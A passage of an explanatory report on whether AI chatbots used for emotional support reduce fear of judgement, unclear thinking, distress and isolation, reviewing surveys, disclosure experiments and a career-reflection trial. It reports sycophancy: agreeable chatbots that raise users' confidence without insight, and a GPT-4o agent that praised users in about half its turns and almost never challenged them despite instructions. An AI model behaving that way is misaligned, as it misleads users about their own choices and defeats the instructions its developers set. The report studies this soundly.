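# Chatbots for reflection and emotional support: the evidence on whether they reduce psychological constraints

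## What counts as a psychological constraint, and how its reduction is measured

An AI chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Most people use chatbots to look things up or get work done, but many also talk to them about their own lives, whether to admit something, think through a decision, try to calm down, or have company. The question is whether these conversations reduce the psychological constraints that were holding the person back, and whether they add new problems, such as firmer belief in a mistaken view or a habit that is hard to break.

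In Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, 39% said chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, and 19% said they do more to help. The split was 36% to 17% for depression and 29% to 22% for stress. Adults under 30 were the most negative about loneliness (49% to 23%), although they use chatbots for support more than any other age group. However, these are opinions about other people's use, and about three in ten respondents weren't sure.

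### How many people use chatbots for support

In February 2026, 10% of US adults said they ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% said they use them for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Among people aged 18 to 29, 20% use them for emotional support, compared with 2% of those 65 and over (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

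Other surveys report quite different numbers, mostly because their questions differ. KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, polled 1,343 adults within days of the Pew survey and found that 16% had used AI for mental health information or advice in the past year, a figure that includes looking up symptoms. Only 9% had talked through personal concerns as they might with a companion, close to Pew's 10%.

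Estimates for young people are further apart. For *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 and found that 19.2% had at some point asked a chatbot for advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier under slightly different wording. In England, only 2.7% of more than 24,000 secondary school students reported using chatbots for mental health support, according to *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026). Wording probably explains part of that sevenfold gap too, since a teenager who once asked ChatGPT about exam nerves may not think of it as mental health support.

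Estimates of use also depend on who is surveyed. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, found that 31% of weekly users turn to chatbots for personal or emotional support at least occasionally, and that 20% of the whole sample had tried a companion app. However, their online panel leans towards keen users: 93% had used a chatbot at least once, compared with 58% of people in the UK in an Ipsos survey for the BBC that they cite. In a survey of 2,028 people by the UK government's AI Security Institute, 33% reported emotional use in the past year, though the question also covered social interaction. Only 8% reported such use weekly and 4% daily, according to the institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

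One of the higher estimates, over 60%, comes from an Ipsos survey of 19,000 adults in 18 countries for the health insurer AXA. Among those aged 18 to 24, the figure was 85% (Euronews, 2026). One review cited in *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* gives a range of 3% to 70% of AI users, which is too wide to be a useful estimate. For the United States, the most defensible estimate is about one in ten adults and about one in five young people.

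### Four kinds of constraint

A psychological constraint is anything in a person's mind or social situation that stops them from speaking, thinking, deciding or acting as they otherwise would. This is a working definition, because the term is not a standard clinical one. This report covers four kinds: fear of judgement, unclear or stuck thinking, distress, and isolation.

These constraints tend to occur together. A man might, for example, run up debts and hide them from his wife because he expects her contempt (fear of judgement). At night he goes over the same sums without reaching a plan. Psychologists call this rumination, which is repetitive thinking about one's distress that leads to no understanding or action. He feels too low to open the bank's letters (distress), and he has no friend he could ring about it (isolation). A chatbot could plausibly help with any one of these without affecting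 the others. For example, he might use it to draft a repayment plan but still not tell his wife about the debts.

Researchers measure each kind of constraint differently. For fear of judgement, they measure self-disclosure (how much personal information someone reveals and how intimate it is) or ask people how judged they felt. For stuck thinking, they use rumination questionnaires or check whether the person reached a decision and stood by it. Distress has the best-established measures, the PHQ-9 for depression (scored 0 to 27) and the GAD-7 for anxiety (0 to 21), with higher scores meaning worse symptoms. For isolation, they use loneliness scales and measures of time spent with other people, which can give different results because people can feel lonely in company.

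The nearest established idea is psychological flexibility, the ability to stay in contact with the present moment, including unpleasant thoughts and feelings, and to persist or change course according to one's values. It is the central concept of acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT), which the psychologist Steven Hayes and his colleagues developed from the 1980s onwards. ACT chiefly aims to increase this flexibility rather than to reduce anxiety. A woman who starts speaking in meetings despite dreading it has become more flexible, even if her dread is as strong as ever.

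The working definition is wider than ACT's. It includes external obstacles, such as having nobody to talk to, which constrain a person however flexibly she thinks. It also counts a fall in distress as a gain in its own right, while ACT treats it as a welcome side effect. This suits the evidence, because chatbot trials mostly use symptom and loneliness scales. However, the definition also covers some useful constraints, so loosening a constraint does not always improve a person's life. For example, doubt stops people from resigning in anger, and fear of what a friend would think stops some bad plans early.

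### The argument to be tested

The case for chatbots as a way of loosening these constraints rests on four premises:

1. People tell a chatbot what they withhold from others.
2. The dialogue brings relief or clarity that writing alone would not.
3. The gain outlasts the conversation and reaches the rest of life.
4. The chatbot does not create a new constraint that cancels the gain.

The first premise is that people tell a chatbot things they hide from their friends, which is a stronger claim than that they keep their chatbot use private. In the survey by McBain and colleagues, 63.3% of the young users had told nobody that they asked a chatbot for mental health advice, but this doesn't show that they told it anything they were hiding from their friends. The premise matters more for some constraints than for others. It isn't needed in the case of a student who tells her friends everything but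 can't choose between two jobs.

The second premise deliberately sets a high bar, because putting a worry into words can help by itself, and a notebook is free, private and carries no risk of flattery. If a chatbot does no better than a notebook, its replies add no benefit, although people may still prefer the chatbot.

Under the third premise, the debtor who feels calmer at midnight but leaves the letters unopened in the morning is still constrained, though an hour's relief is worth having. The fourth premise concerns the net result, so harms must be weighed against benefits. The main possible harms are that a chatbot agrees with its user without good reason, and that the user relies on it instead of their own judgement or other people.

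### Three kinds of chatbot

General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are built for any task. People use them for counselling, although their developers did not design them specifically for it, as *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* points out. Purpose-built chatbots, such as Therabot, Kai and Mindsurf, are designed for mental health or coaching. Companion chatbots, such as Replika, act as a friend or partner. These categories can overlap. For example, *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* groups Replika with apps marketed for mental health.

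In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published ELIZA, a program that could imitate a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and turning the user's statements into questions. Some people confided in it despite its simple method. Woebot, launched in 2017, used replies written in advance by its makers to take users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, a treatment that works on habits of thought and behaviour. Today's chatbots run on language models, which generate each reply from patterns learned in vast amounts of text. They can therefore respond to anything a user types, but nobody can check all the replies beforehand.

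Because of these differences, a good trial result for a purpose-built chatbot backed by clinicians is weak evidence about emotional support conversations with ChatGPT, which many people start without planning to. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of a Reddit community on AI companionship, whose members had mostly stumbled on emotional support while using general-purpose products. It also cites industry reports that roughly 3% of conversations with such products involve emotional support, which is still a very large number of conversations.

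### How to read the trials

In the survey by McBain and colleagues, 91.7% of those who had asked a chatbot for advice called the advice somewhat or very helpful. But these people had chosen to ask a chatbot, which may have biased their ratings. Shi and colleagues tested how much that choice matters by letting participants choose between a human listener and an AI, then randomly assigning them to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. Only those who had chosen the AI rated its support above the human's.

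Self-selection can also make chatbots look less effective than they are. Nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have turned to it for help with mental health, and the share is almost half among those in severe distress (Gawel, 2026, *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*). Users may well look worse off than non-users, then, even if the chatbot is helping them. Randomisation deals with both problems because the groups differ at the start only by chance, so any sizeable gap at the end probably comes from the treatment.

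Researchers who measure twenty outcomes will usually find that one or two have moved by chance, and they may be tempted to write the paper about those. Preregistration guards against this by having them publish their hypotheses and planned analyses before they see the data. Preregistered studies can still include exploratory measures, so it is worth checking which results were main hypotheses. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) preregistered all five studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, but they marked satisfaction with real-world social interactions, which features in the title, as exploratory, so that result deserves less weight than a main hypothesis.

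The choice of comparison group probably matters most. With a waitlist control, the comparison group gets nothing during the trial and receives the treatment afterwards. This accounts for people who sign up at a low point, as many do, and would have improved anyway. It doesn't account for other things that come with using a chatbot, such as the daily routine, the time set aside for one's troubles, and the expectation of getting better. People on a waitlist may also put off seeking other help while they wait. An active control, in which the comparison group does something that takes similar effort, such as journaling, removes most of these differences between the groups.

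Researchers usually report the gap between groups as an effect size, often Cohen's d. They subtract one group's average from the other's and divide by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely individual scores spread:

d = (comparison group's average − chatbot group's average) ÷ SD

By convention, a d of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.8 means that the average person in the chatbot group is doing better than about 79% of the comparison group. At 0.2 that falls to 58%, where 50% would mean no difference. A gap is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that big, and in a large enough trial even a trivial gap will be statistically significant.

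A hypothetical trial shows how much the choice of comparison group can affect a chatbot's measured benefit. The trial randomly assigns 300 people with moderate depression to three equal groups. One group talks to a chatbot and another writes in a diary, each for ten minutes a day, and the third is on a waiting list. The standard deviation is 5 points throughout.

| Group | PHQ-9 at the start | PHQ-9 after four weeks | Chatbot's effect size against this group |
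|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 14 | 9 | – |
| Waitlist | 14 | 13 | 0.8 |
| Diary | 14 | 9 | 0 |

Without the diary group, the researchers could truthfully have reported a large effect, with the average user now below 10, the usual cut-off for probable depression. But ten minutes of writing did just as much, so the chatbot looks useless when compared with the diary group. Both comparisons are correct. Using the chatbot was better than doing nothing, but the conversation had no detectable benefit beyond that of putting feelings into words.

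A chatbot may still be useful even if it does no better than a diary in a trial. With 100 people per group, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 1.4 points either way, so the trial could miss a small benefit. The chatbot may also be the better recommendation if most people give up a diary within a fortnight but keep talking to a chatbot.

The timing of a measurement also affects what it shows. Someone who opens a chatbot at the worst moment of the evening will often feel better half an hour later regardless of what it replies, because the distress would have eased anyway. A mood rating taken straight after the chat includes that improvement. The PHQ-9 covers the previous two weeks, so it barely registers a good half hour and is much better suited to measuring lasting change. Ibrahim and colleagues measured both immediate and later effects in a three-week study of 1,364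 people. Participants who talked to an agreeable chatbot felt good after their sessions but didn't get the later benefits that support from other people usually brings. Three weeks is still short, and participants had the chatbot throughout. To find out whether a gain lasts without the chatbot, researchers have to take it away and measure again some weeks later.

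## Whether people tell a chatbot what they would not tell a person

The first premise is that people tell a chatbot what they withhold from other people. The usual explanation is fear of judgement, the expectation that others will think worse of you if you tell them something. This fear keeps people quiet with friends and partners, and sometimes with doctors and therapists, who can't help with problems they don't know about.

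Many users say that a chatbot doesn't judge them, but this doesn't show that they tell it more than they would tell a person, or that telling it more helps them. A man hiding his debts from his wife might feel safe with ChatGPT and still ask it only about interest rates, or he might type out the whole story and feel no better.

### The early experiments

*It's Only a Computer*, a 2014 study by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues at the University of Southern California's Institute for Creative Technologies, tested whether people are less guarded when they believe no human is listening. The team recruited 239 people to talk to an animated interviewer on a screen, which asked about their background, their sleep and other symptoms, and what they were proudest of. They told some participants that the interviewer was a computer program, and the others that a colleague in another room was controlling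 it and could see and hear them. A person ran some of the sessions and software ran the rest, regardless of what the team had told the participants.

People who believed they were talking to a program reported less fear of negative evaluation and less impression management (presenting oneself in a flattering light). Whether a person or a program actually controlled the interviewer made no difference to either. The paper gives an effect size of 0.75 for the difference in fear, but its averages and standard errors imply about 0.4. The researchers also excluded more than a third of the participants, mostly because they later misidentified who had controlled the interviewer. Such exclusions can undo some of the benefit of randomisation.

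Gratch and colleagues acknowledged that they had measured how people felt about disclosing, not how much they disclosed. USC ICT's *Dr. Gale Lucas's Human-AI Interaction Research Featured in Fast Company* (2025) reports that in the better-known companion paper by Lucas and colleagues, human observers and facial-expression software both found more openness, including more displays of sadness, among those who believed the interviewer was automated. The comparison, however, was with an unseen stranger watching on a screen. Some of the effect may come from how unpleasant that is, and people might have been more open in an ordinary conversation with a person.

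Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018) found that people disclosed just as much when they were told their chat partner was a chatbot as when they were told it was a person. Ho explains in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health* that the researchers randomly assigned people to discuss either their feelings about a problem or their schedule for the day. Every participant chatted with a human, but the researchers told some of them that it was a chatbot. Talking about feelings left people feeling better than talking about schedules did, by the same amount whether they had been told their partner was a chatbot or a person.

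The study had only 98 participants, according to *Replika in the Metaverse*. If half were told their partner was a chatbot and half were told it was a person, the study had roughly an even chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, so it doesn't show that the two labels have equal effects. It also provides little evidence about the chatbots of the time, because people wrote the replies. Ho and her colleagues used human partners because chatbots couldn't yet respond well to someone's feelings.

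### Feeling less judged without saying more

*Digital Confessions* (2024), a later experiment, measured both fear of judgement and disclosure in 286 people who talked to either a human or a chatbot. Those who talked to the chatbot feared judgement less but did not rate their disclosures as more intimate. People also trusted the human more, which may have offset the advantage of feeling less judged. Only feeling anonymous directly predicted more intimate disclosure.

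Some people disclose less to a machine than to a person. In *Tell me more! Assessing interactions with social robots from speech* (2020), Laban, George and colleagues ran three laboratory experiments with 26, 27 and 61 participants, who each answered questions from a person, a small humanoid robot and a voice assistant. Overall, participants disclosed most to the person. But the questions covered student life and general experiences, so most participants probably had little to be ashamed of.

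The topic probably explains much of the disagreement. A meta-analysis by Weisband and Kiesler, cited by Gratch and colleagues, found that people reveal more on computer forms than by traditional methods, especially about anything illegal, unethical or stigmatised. *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (2025) describes a study by Pickard and colleagues in which people were more willing to disclose shame to a voice without a body than to a human interviewer. (CUIs are conversational user interfaces, such as chatbots and voice assistants.) But people can also feel judged by a chatbot and hold back as a result, according to the same paper.

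Personality probably matters too. *Virtual humans elicit socially anxious interactants' verbal self-disclosure* cites research showing that socially anxious people disclose less than others face to face but open up more online, where there are fewer facial expressions and gestures to worry about. The premise is therefore more plausible for anxious people with something shameful to say than for relaxed people discussing their studies.

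Frattaroli's meta-analysis of 146 randomised studies found that disclosure improved well-being, according to *Eliciting a User's Preferences by the Self-Disclosure of Socially Assistive Robots*. But the way people disclose also matters. In *An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events*, participants who tried to see a stressful event differently as they described it reported fewer negative emotions than those who focused on their feelings. The size of this difference depended on the kind of reply they received. Someone could therefore confide fully in a chatbot without benefiting much.

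### Choosing between a human and an AI listener

Shi and colleagues studied expectations on a much larger scale, in three experiments with 1,951 people. Participants recalled a significant emotional experience from the past month, good or bad. They rated what it would be like to share it with an AI and with a human stranger, and said which they would prefer. On average, they expected the stranger to be more judgemental (d = 0.71) but also more supportive (d = 0.43).

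These averages combine two groups with very different expectations. The table shows which listener each group expected to do better and by how many points on a seven-point scale.

| Expected quality | Everyone (1,894 after exclusions) | Chose the AI (1,279) | Chose the human (615) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less judgement | AI by 1.32 | AI by 1.93 | No clear difference |
| More emotional support | Human by 0.79 | Human by 0.10 | Human by 2.24 |
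| More confidentiality | AI by 0.39 | AI by 1.04 | Human by 0.97 |
| Better advice | No clear difference | AI by 0.63 | Human by 1.26 |

People who chose the AI expected it to be nearly as supportive as a person and far less judgemental. Those who chose the human didn't expect any more judgement from a person than from a machine, so a chatbot would not have reduced their fear of being judged. However, two of the four items on the judgement scale are about whether people could be honest about their emotions and true to themselves, which is closer to expecting to disclose than to expecting no judgement.

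About two thirds of participants chose the AI, but the only alternative was a stranger. Before a separate 28-day trial, the same team asked people whom they would choose for personal issues, without specifying that the human would be a stranger. People could pick both options, and 82% picked a human while 25% picked a chatbot.

In the second and third experiments, participants then had their five-minute chats with a randomly assigned listener and knew whether it was an AI or another participant. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o in one experiment and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Human and AI listeners had matching instructions to be supportive and empathetic.

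Among people who had chosen the AI, those who got it were 1.22 points more satisfied on a seven-point scale than those who got a human instead. They also gave higher ratings for empathy and enjoyment, and were more eager to continue. Among people who had asked for a human, the AI did no better than the human on empathy, enjoyment or eagerness to continue. Those who got the AI were about half a point more satisfied, but this difference was significant only in the combined data from both experiments.

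Participants also wrote more to the AI, at about 29 words per message compared with 21 to a human. This may not reflect greater disclosure, because the AI's own messages averaged 57 words and the human listeners' only 15, and long messages may prompt long replies. Word counts also don't measure how intimate the messages were. Participants had already described the experience to the researchers in a text box before choosing a listener, so they were willing to disclose it to at least some people.

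### Why AI replies seem more empathic

These results change how to interpret the many experiments in which people rated AI-written replies to emotional messages as more empathic than human-written ones, even when the humans were doctors or professional supporters. Shi and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found an average AI advantage of d = 0.55 for short replies. But in most of these experiments, the raters didn't know who had written the replies and hadn't chosen the source.

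Blind ratings are a fair way to compare the quality of the writing, but people who open ChatGPT know that they are talking to a machine. Several studies have found that labelling a reply as AI-written lowers both its perceived empathy and people's satisfaction with it. The participants in the five-minute chats also knew the source, and the AI's advantage in perceived empathy appeared only among those who had wanted an AI. The difference didn't come from the AI's replies, which a language model graded as equally empathic whether or not the user had asked for an AI. In an experiment by Wenger and colleagues, participants knew the source and still rated the AI's empathy above the human's, which fits this pattern because all of them had received the source they chose.

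Labelling a partner as human or AI also affects closeness. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had 492 German students exchange increasingly personal answers with a partner. The partner's answers had been prepared in advance by either other students or an AI playing fictional students. When the researchers presented the AI as human, participants felt closer to it than to the real students, apparently because it revealed more about itself. But those revelations were invented, and an ordinary chatbot that is open about being a machine has no such life story to share.

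When the students believed their partner was an AI, they felt less close and wrote shorter answers. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* reports a similar but modest effect on disclosure. This seems to conflict with the longer messages that participants wrote to the AI in the five-minute chats. One explanation is that Kleinert and colleagues asked students to get to know a stranger, and the students may have seen little point in befriending a program, whereas people who want to describe an upsetting week have a reason to write even if they aren't looking for a friend.

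### What users say they disclose, and why

Interviews come closest to testing this directly, because researchers can ask people what they have kept from others. For *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in the UK who had mental health conditions and used chatbots for support. One man said he had told ChatGPT things he deliberately withheld from his therapist, adding, "I know it wouldn't judge me." Another found sexual anxiety too embarrassing to raise easily with a counsellor or doctor and preferred to ask Microsoft's Copilot about it. Eleven of the 20 described wanting an outlet that wouldn't judge them.

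Some people confided in a chatbot to avoid burdening others, and don't seem to have feared contempt. The man who held back from his therapist also talked to ChatGPT every day about his worries while his father had cancer, because he didn't want to burden his father with them. A woman said she had friends but didn't want to lean on them. A chatbot may suit this purpose particularly well because no other person has to take on the user's worries.

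Posting anonymously doesn't always remove the fear of other people's judgement, because the person posting still has to hear it. *Avoiding Social Judgment, Seeking Privacy* (2026) examined why mothers were taking questions to chatbots instead of Facebook groups. The groups allowed anonymous posts, but administrators could still see who had written them. One mother said that hostile comments could easily break her even if her name were hidden.

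Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, found much the same reasons in Reddit discussions: anonymity, constant availability, no judgement and no burden on anyone else. These accounts strongly suggest that some people tell chatbots things they hide from people close to them, but they can't show how common this is, because the researchers studied people who already used chatbots or chose to post about them.

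### Whether the conversation is confidential

Chatbots appeal to people partly because they seem private, but that impression gives users no legal protection. Therapists have a professional duty of confidentiality. In the United States, federal courts have also recognised a privilege for psychotherapy since the Supreme Court's 1996 decision in *Jaffee v. Redmond*, so a court generally can't make a therapist reveal what a patient said. A conversation with a general-purpose chatbot doesn't get the same protection merely because it resembles therapy.

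Deleting a chat may not remove it immediately, either, and a court can override a company's normal deletion policy. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright lawsuit by the *New York Times*. That obligation ended later the same year. The debtor's wife could also read his confession by picking up his unlocked phone.

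*Digital Confessions* linked intimate disclosure to feeling anonymous, so some people may be opening up because of a belief that is partly false. Arguably, though, many users understand the risks, and friends aren't perfectly confidential either. Purohit and Heuer found that participants often took their own steps to protect their privacy. *Empathetic responses by AI legal assistants and user over-disclosure* raises another concern, that feeling close to an AI may lead people to share more than their task requires, including information about someone else.

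Some people mainly fear what will happen to the information they share. *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017) discusses soldiers who hide symptoms because a record of them could damage their careers. These soldiers need real confidentiality, which a kinder or more neutral listener doesn't by itself provide. A chatbot that only feels private could leave them worse off than if they had said nothing.

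### Whether it becomes easier to tell people

Another objection is that avoiding judgement may prolong the fear of it. Someone who discusses embarrassing subjects only with a chatbot never finds out how people would have reacted. In treatment for social anxiety, by contrast, patients usually face the situations they dread gradually and find that most go better than they feared.

The five-minute chats offer some support for this. After talking to a human stranger, participants rated the person as 1.23 points less judgemental than they had expected (d = 1.02), a difference nearly as large as the gap they had expected between humans and AI. The listeners had been told to be supportive, and a spouse hearing about hidden debts might react very differently. Still, five minutes with a stranger was enough to show that most of the fear of their judgement was unfounded. However, people who had asked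 for a human found their chats less supportive than they had hoped.

The conversation also affected whom people wanted to talk to next. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70% said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a human. In the 28-day trial, preferences also shifted towards AI after personal conversations. If people act on these preferences, those who confide in a chatbot could get less practice talking to humans.

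On the other hand, people can use a chatbot to rehearse. Huang and colleagues found Reddit users preparing for difficult conversations this way. One of the people Purohit and Heuer interviewed said that ChatGPT had asked whether he could raise a problem at work with his manager, and another wanted it to pass her thoughts on to her therapist. Saying something to a chatbot first plausibly makes it easier to say to a person.

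No study appears to have shown that telling a chatbot something makes it easier to tell people later. The nearest evidence is a trial in Mexico in which use of psychotherapy increased, but someone can start therapy and still hide their debts from their spouse. Researchers could test the question directly by recruiting people who are keeping something from someone close to them, randomly assigning them to discuss it with a chatbot or write about it in a diary, and asking a few months later whether they had told that person.

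## Whether dialogue with a chatbot clarifies thinking and decisions

The second premise was that dialogue helps people work out what to do about a problem more than writing alone does. The fair test is to compare a chatbot with the same questions on a written form. Two randomised trials have come close to doing this, and the chatbot wasn't clearly better in either.

### What counts as clearer thinking

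Reflection means examining one's own experience in a way that leads to understanding or a decision. Rumination leads to neither, but the two can look alike at first. For example, someone who types out their debts one night is reflecting if they end up with a repayment plan, but ruminating if they just type out the same sums the next night. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking Negative Cycles* that reflection can become rumination when people don't act on what they have understood. A chatbot that is available all night could plausibly make either reflection or rumination easier.

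A user can also come away from a chatbot feeling more certain without having gained any insight. Insight is a conclusion about oneself drawn from experience, such as noticing that every job one has enjoyed involved teaching. Laboratory experiments on sycophancy have found that a chatbot can raise users' confidence simply by agreeing with them.

A tool can help people explore their options without helping them settle on one. More doubt would set back a student who is torn between nursing and accounting and needs to decide, but it might help a student who chose accounting at 15 to please her father and may need to reconsider.

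### How a chatbot could help

Unlike a blank page, a chatbot can ask a follow-up question when an answer is vague. It can restate what users have written, so they can notice if it isn't quite what they meant. It can also suggest another way of seeing the situation or describe how it might look to someone else involved. A printed list of questions can prompt some of this thinking, but it can't respond to the answers.

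In cognitive restructuring, a core technique of cognitive behavioural therapy, the patient picks out a distressing thought, checks it against the evidence and looks for a more accurate one. Cognitive reappraisal is a broader term for reinterpreting a situation to change how one feels about it.

Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues built a chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-4o that takes users through 11 questions based on these ideas (*User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress*, 2026). Suppose the debtor tries it. The chatbot first asks what the situation is and which part troubles him most. He writes that everything is a mess. Unlike a form, the chatbot responds by asking for a detail, and he names the unopened letter from the bank. It then asks what he is thinking and which thought is the worst, and he answers that his wife will leave him if she finds out. Next he describes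 what he feels when he thinks this (dread) and what he does about it (he hides the letters and avoids her in the evenings). For the seventh question, he sets this out as a chain from trigger to thought, feeling and behaviour. He can now see that he is hiding the letters because of a prediction about his wife that he has never tested.

The eighth question is the first about changing the thought. It asks whether the trigger justifies the strength of his reaction. The ninth and tenth invite him to treat the trigger as a challenge instead of a threat and to look for new perspectives, and the last asks how this might change his reactions in future. He might conclude that his wife would be angry about the debts but angrier about another year of secrecy. The chatbot doesn't supply this thought, because its instructions rule out advice and ready-made reinterpretations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues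 put these questions last because it is hard to re-examine a thought before laying out the feelings and behaviour that go with it.

The example also shows a limit of the method. The debt is a real threat, and if the man learns to see it as an opportunity for growth, he may feel better but will still pay the same interest. Cognitive restructuring is more useful for his prediction about his wife, which may well be wrong.

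Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried the chatbot with 100 employees of a large US technology company, who each discussed a stressful situation at work. Their average stress rating fell from 3.38 to 3.09 on a five-point scale. They also came to see stress as somewhat less harmful, but their sense of being able to cope didn't improve significantly. Some left with a practical plan. One person, nervous about presenting to customers in a second language, decided to use automatic captions.

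However, the study had no comparison group and left out anyone who gave up partway, and participants gave their second rating straight after the session. One participant described the exercise as similar to journaling but more structured, so the structure might have been enough without the chatbot.

A small study by Kim and colleagues suggests that good questions can help a fair amount without dialogue. For 15 days, 20 people recorded voice notes about something they kept regretting or wishing for. They also imagined how past events could have gone differently and made if-then plans, such as "if a letter comes from the bank, I'll open it before dinner". The researchers randomly gave half of them detailed prompts based on a psychological model of how people regulate their emotions, and the other half a single minimal prompt.

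Coping flexibility, the ability to switch to another way of coping when one isn't working, improved in both groups. The group with detailed prompts thought of more alternatives and carried out more of their plans. Each group had just ten people, but the groups differed only in their prompts, so a chatbot's replies can't explain the difference.

Guided dialogues have had some success on a larger scale. Schöne, Salecha and colleagues tested four chatbots in a preregistered experiment with 2,922 people, reported in *Structured AI Dialogues Can Increase Happiness and Meaning in Life*. One chatbot asked people to reflect on what gives their lives meaning. But people can feel happier, or find more meaning in life, without understanding a particular problem any better.

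### The career-reflection trial

Serena Soh and colleagues made a more direct comparison of dialogue and writing in a trial in which young adults spent four days thinking about their careers. Soh wanted to find out whether AI agents were a promising way to offer this kind of support to large numbers of young people. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027), a later analysis of the conversations, reports the trial's design and results.

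The researchers randomly assigned participants to talk to a GPT-4o agent or to answer nearly identical questions on a written form. On the first day, participants chose a career goal that suited their interests, values and skills. On the second day, they picked one obstacle and a strategy for dealing with it, and on the third they turned the strategy into three steps with dates. On the last day, they imagined their future selves and the people who could support them. They answered further surveys at the end of the programme and a month later.

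Soh and colleagues ran the trial first with 165 students and then with a national US sample of 277 people, of whom 224 finished. In the national sample, participants in both groups wrote about 1,400 words each over the four days, so the form didn't involve less writing. Daily surveys showed improvements in both groups, but at the end, people who had used the agent were slightly less settled than those who had used the form.

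The table gives the differences in the national sample as standardised coefficients (β). A positive number means the agent group scored higher, and zero means no difference.

| Outcome | β for the agent group |
|---|---|
| Exploring current commitments in depth | −0.08 |
| Identifying with one's commitments | −0.07 |
| Making career commitments | −0.07 |
| Making commitments in general | −0.05 |
| Career doubt | 0.04 |
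| Career flexibility | 0.06 |
| Sense of purpose and meaning | −0.08 |
| Exploring a broad range of careers (one month later) | 0.13 |

Even on the most generous reading of the coefficients, the differences at the end of the programme were below 0.2 standard deviations, too small to notice in a friend. Career doubt was also an exploratory outcome, not a preregistered one.

Some of this may be good for users. People aged 18 to 30 often change careers, and someone who is more flexible and still looking around a month later may end up in a better job. Soh and colleagues reported the gains in flexibility and breadth without judging whether they were good for users. But the programme was meant to help people commit as well as explore. The agent group also had smaller daily gains in positive mood and finished with a weaker sense of purpose, so they don't seem to have been content with being more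 open and less certain.

The trial counts against the chatbot on the second premise, because the dialogue brought no more clarity about careers than the form did, and possibly a little less. A form is also much cheaper to run. In *Letters from Future Self* (2025), young adults exchanged letters with an imagined future self, and the career benefits were similar with and without a language model.

### What the agent did in its conversations

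Nepal and colleagues examined all 17,930 conversation turns from the two studies to find out why the agent had done no better. Two people coded a sample of turns by hand, noting what the agent did (such as praising, advising or challenging) and how certain the participants sounded. The researchers then checked language models against the human coders and used the models to label the remaining turns.

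The agent in the national study had instructions not to be overly agreeable or automatically validate everything the user said, but it validated participants in 51.7% of its turns. About 40% of these validations were probably brief openers such as "Great", which leaves praise with some content in about a third of all turns. The validation rate was roughly the same whether people were exploring options, describing a bad day or typing a few words, and it rose to 67% after they committed to something.

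The instructions also asked for gently challenging questions, but the agent challenged participants in only 1.2% of its turns. More than half of the participants were never challenged during the four days. The rate was 1.1% in the earlier student study, whose instructions hadn't mentioned challenging, so adding the instruction seems to have made no difference. The human coders agreed less about challenges than about anything else, but challenges would probably have been rare under any reasonable definition.

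The agent was better at following rules that are easy to check. It kept 72% of its replies within the two-sentence limit and carried out its scripted ending in 98% of sessions. GPT-4o was no longer a leading model when Nepal and colleagues did their analysis, and newer models may respond better to an instruction to challenge. But a developer can't assume such an instruction works without reading the transcripts.

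Participants ended up less sure of themselves, but the data don't suggest that the praise caused this. The share of turns containing praise ranged from 24% to 73% across participants, and those who received more did no worse on any outcome. More doubtful people did receive more praise, but they had been more doubtful before the programme began.

This finding has two limits. Every participant received some praise, so the researchers couldn't tell what would have happened without any. They also measured praise and reassurance, not agreement with bad ideas. Praising a sensible plan does little harm, but nobody could objectively score whether a participant's career choice was sensible.

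Participants who talked to the agent sounded slightly more certain by the end of a session, averaging 4.11 on a five-point scale in their first message and 4.32 in their last. But they ended the programme with slightly more doubt than people who had filled in a form. Sounding sure at the end of a conversation is therefore weak evidence that someone has settled something.

Insight was rare and came mostly on the first day, when the questions were about participants' pasts. It appeared in 14.6% of their messages that day, compared with 2.8% during planning. At the end of the programme, about two thirds of the participants who described its effect on how they saw themselves reported no change.

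### Pressure to decide

Only one feature of the conversations was reliably associated with a worse outcome. The more often the agent asked participants to decide on something, the more doubt they reported at the end. Participants who received one standard deviation more such requests than average tended to report a quarter of a standard deviation more doubt (β = 0.25, 95% CI 0.14 to 0.36), after adjusting for initial doubt, age and gender.

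The written form included prompts for the same decisions, but each appeared only once, and people could move on whatever they wrote. The agent usually asked again if people hesitated. In one conversation, it asked a participant to choose between seeking advice and applying widely for jobs. The participant wanted to do both, so the agent asked which they would realistically try first, and the participant guessed.

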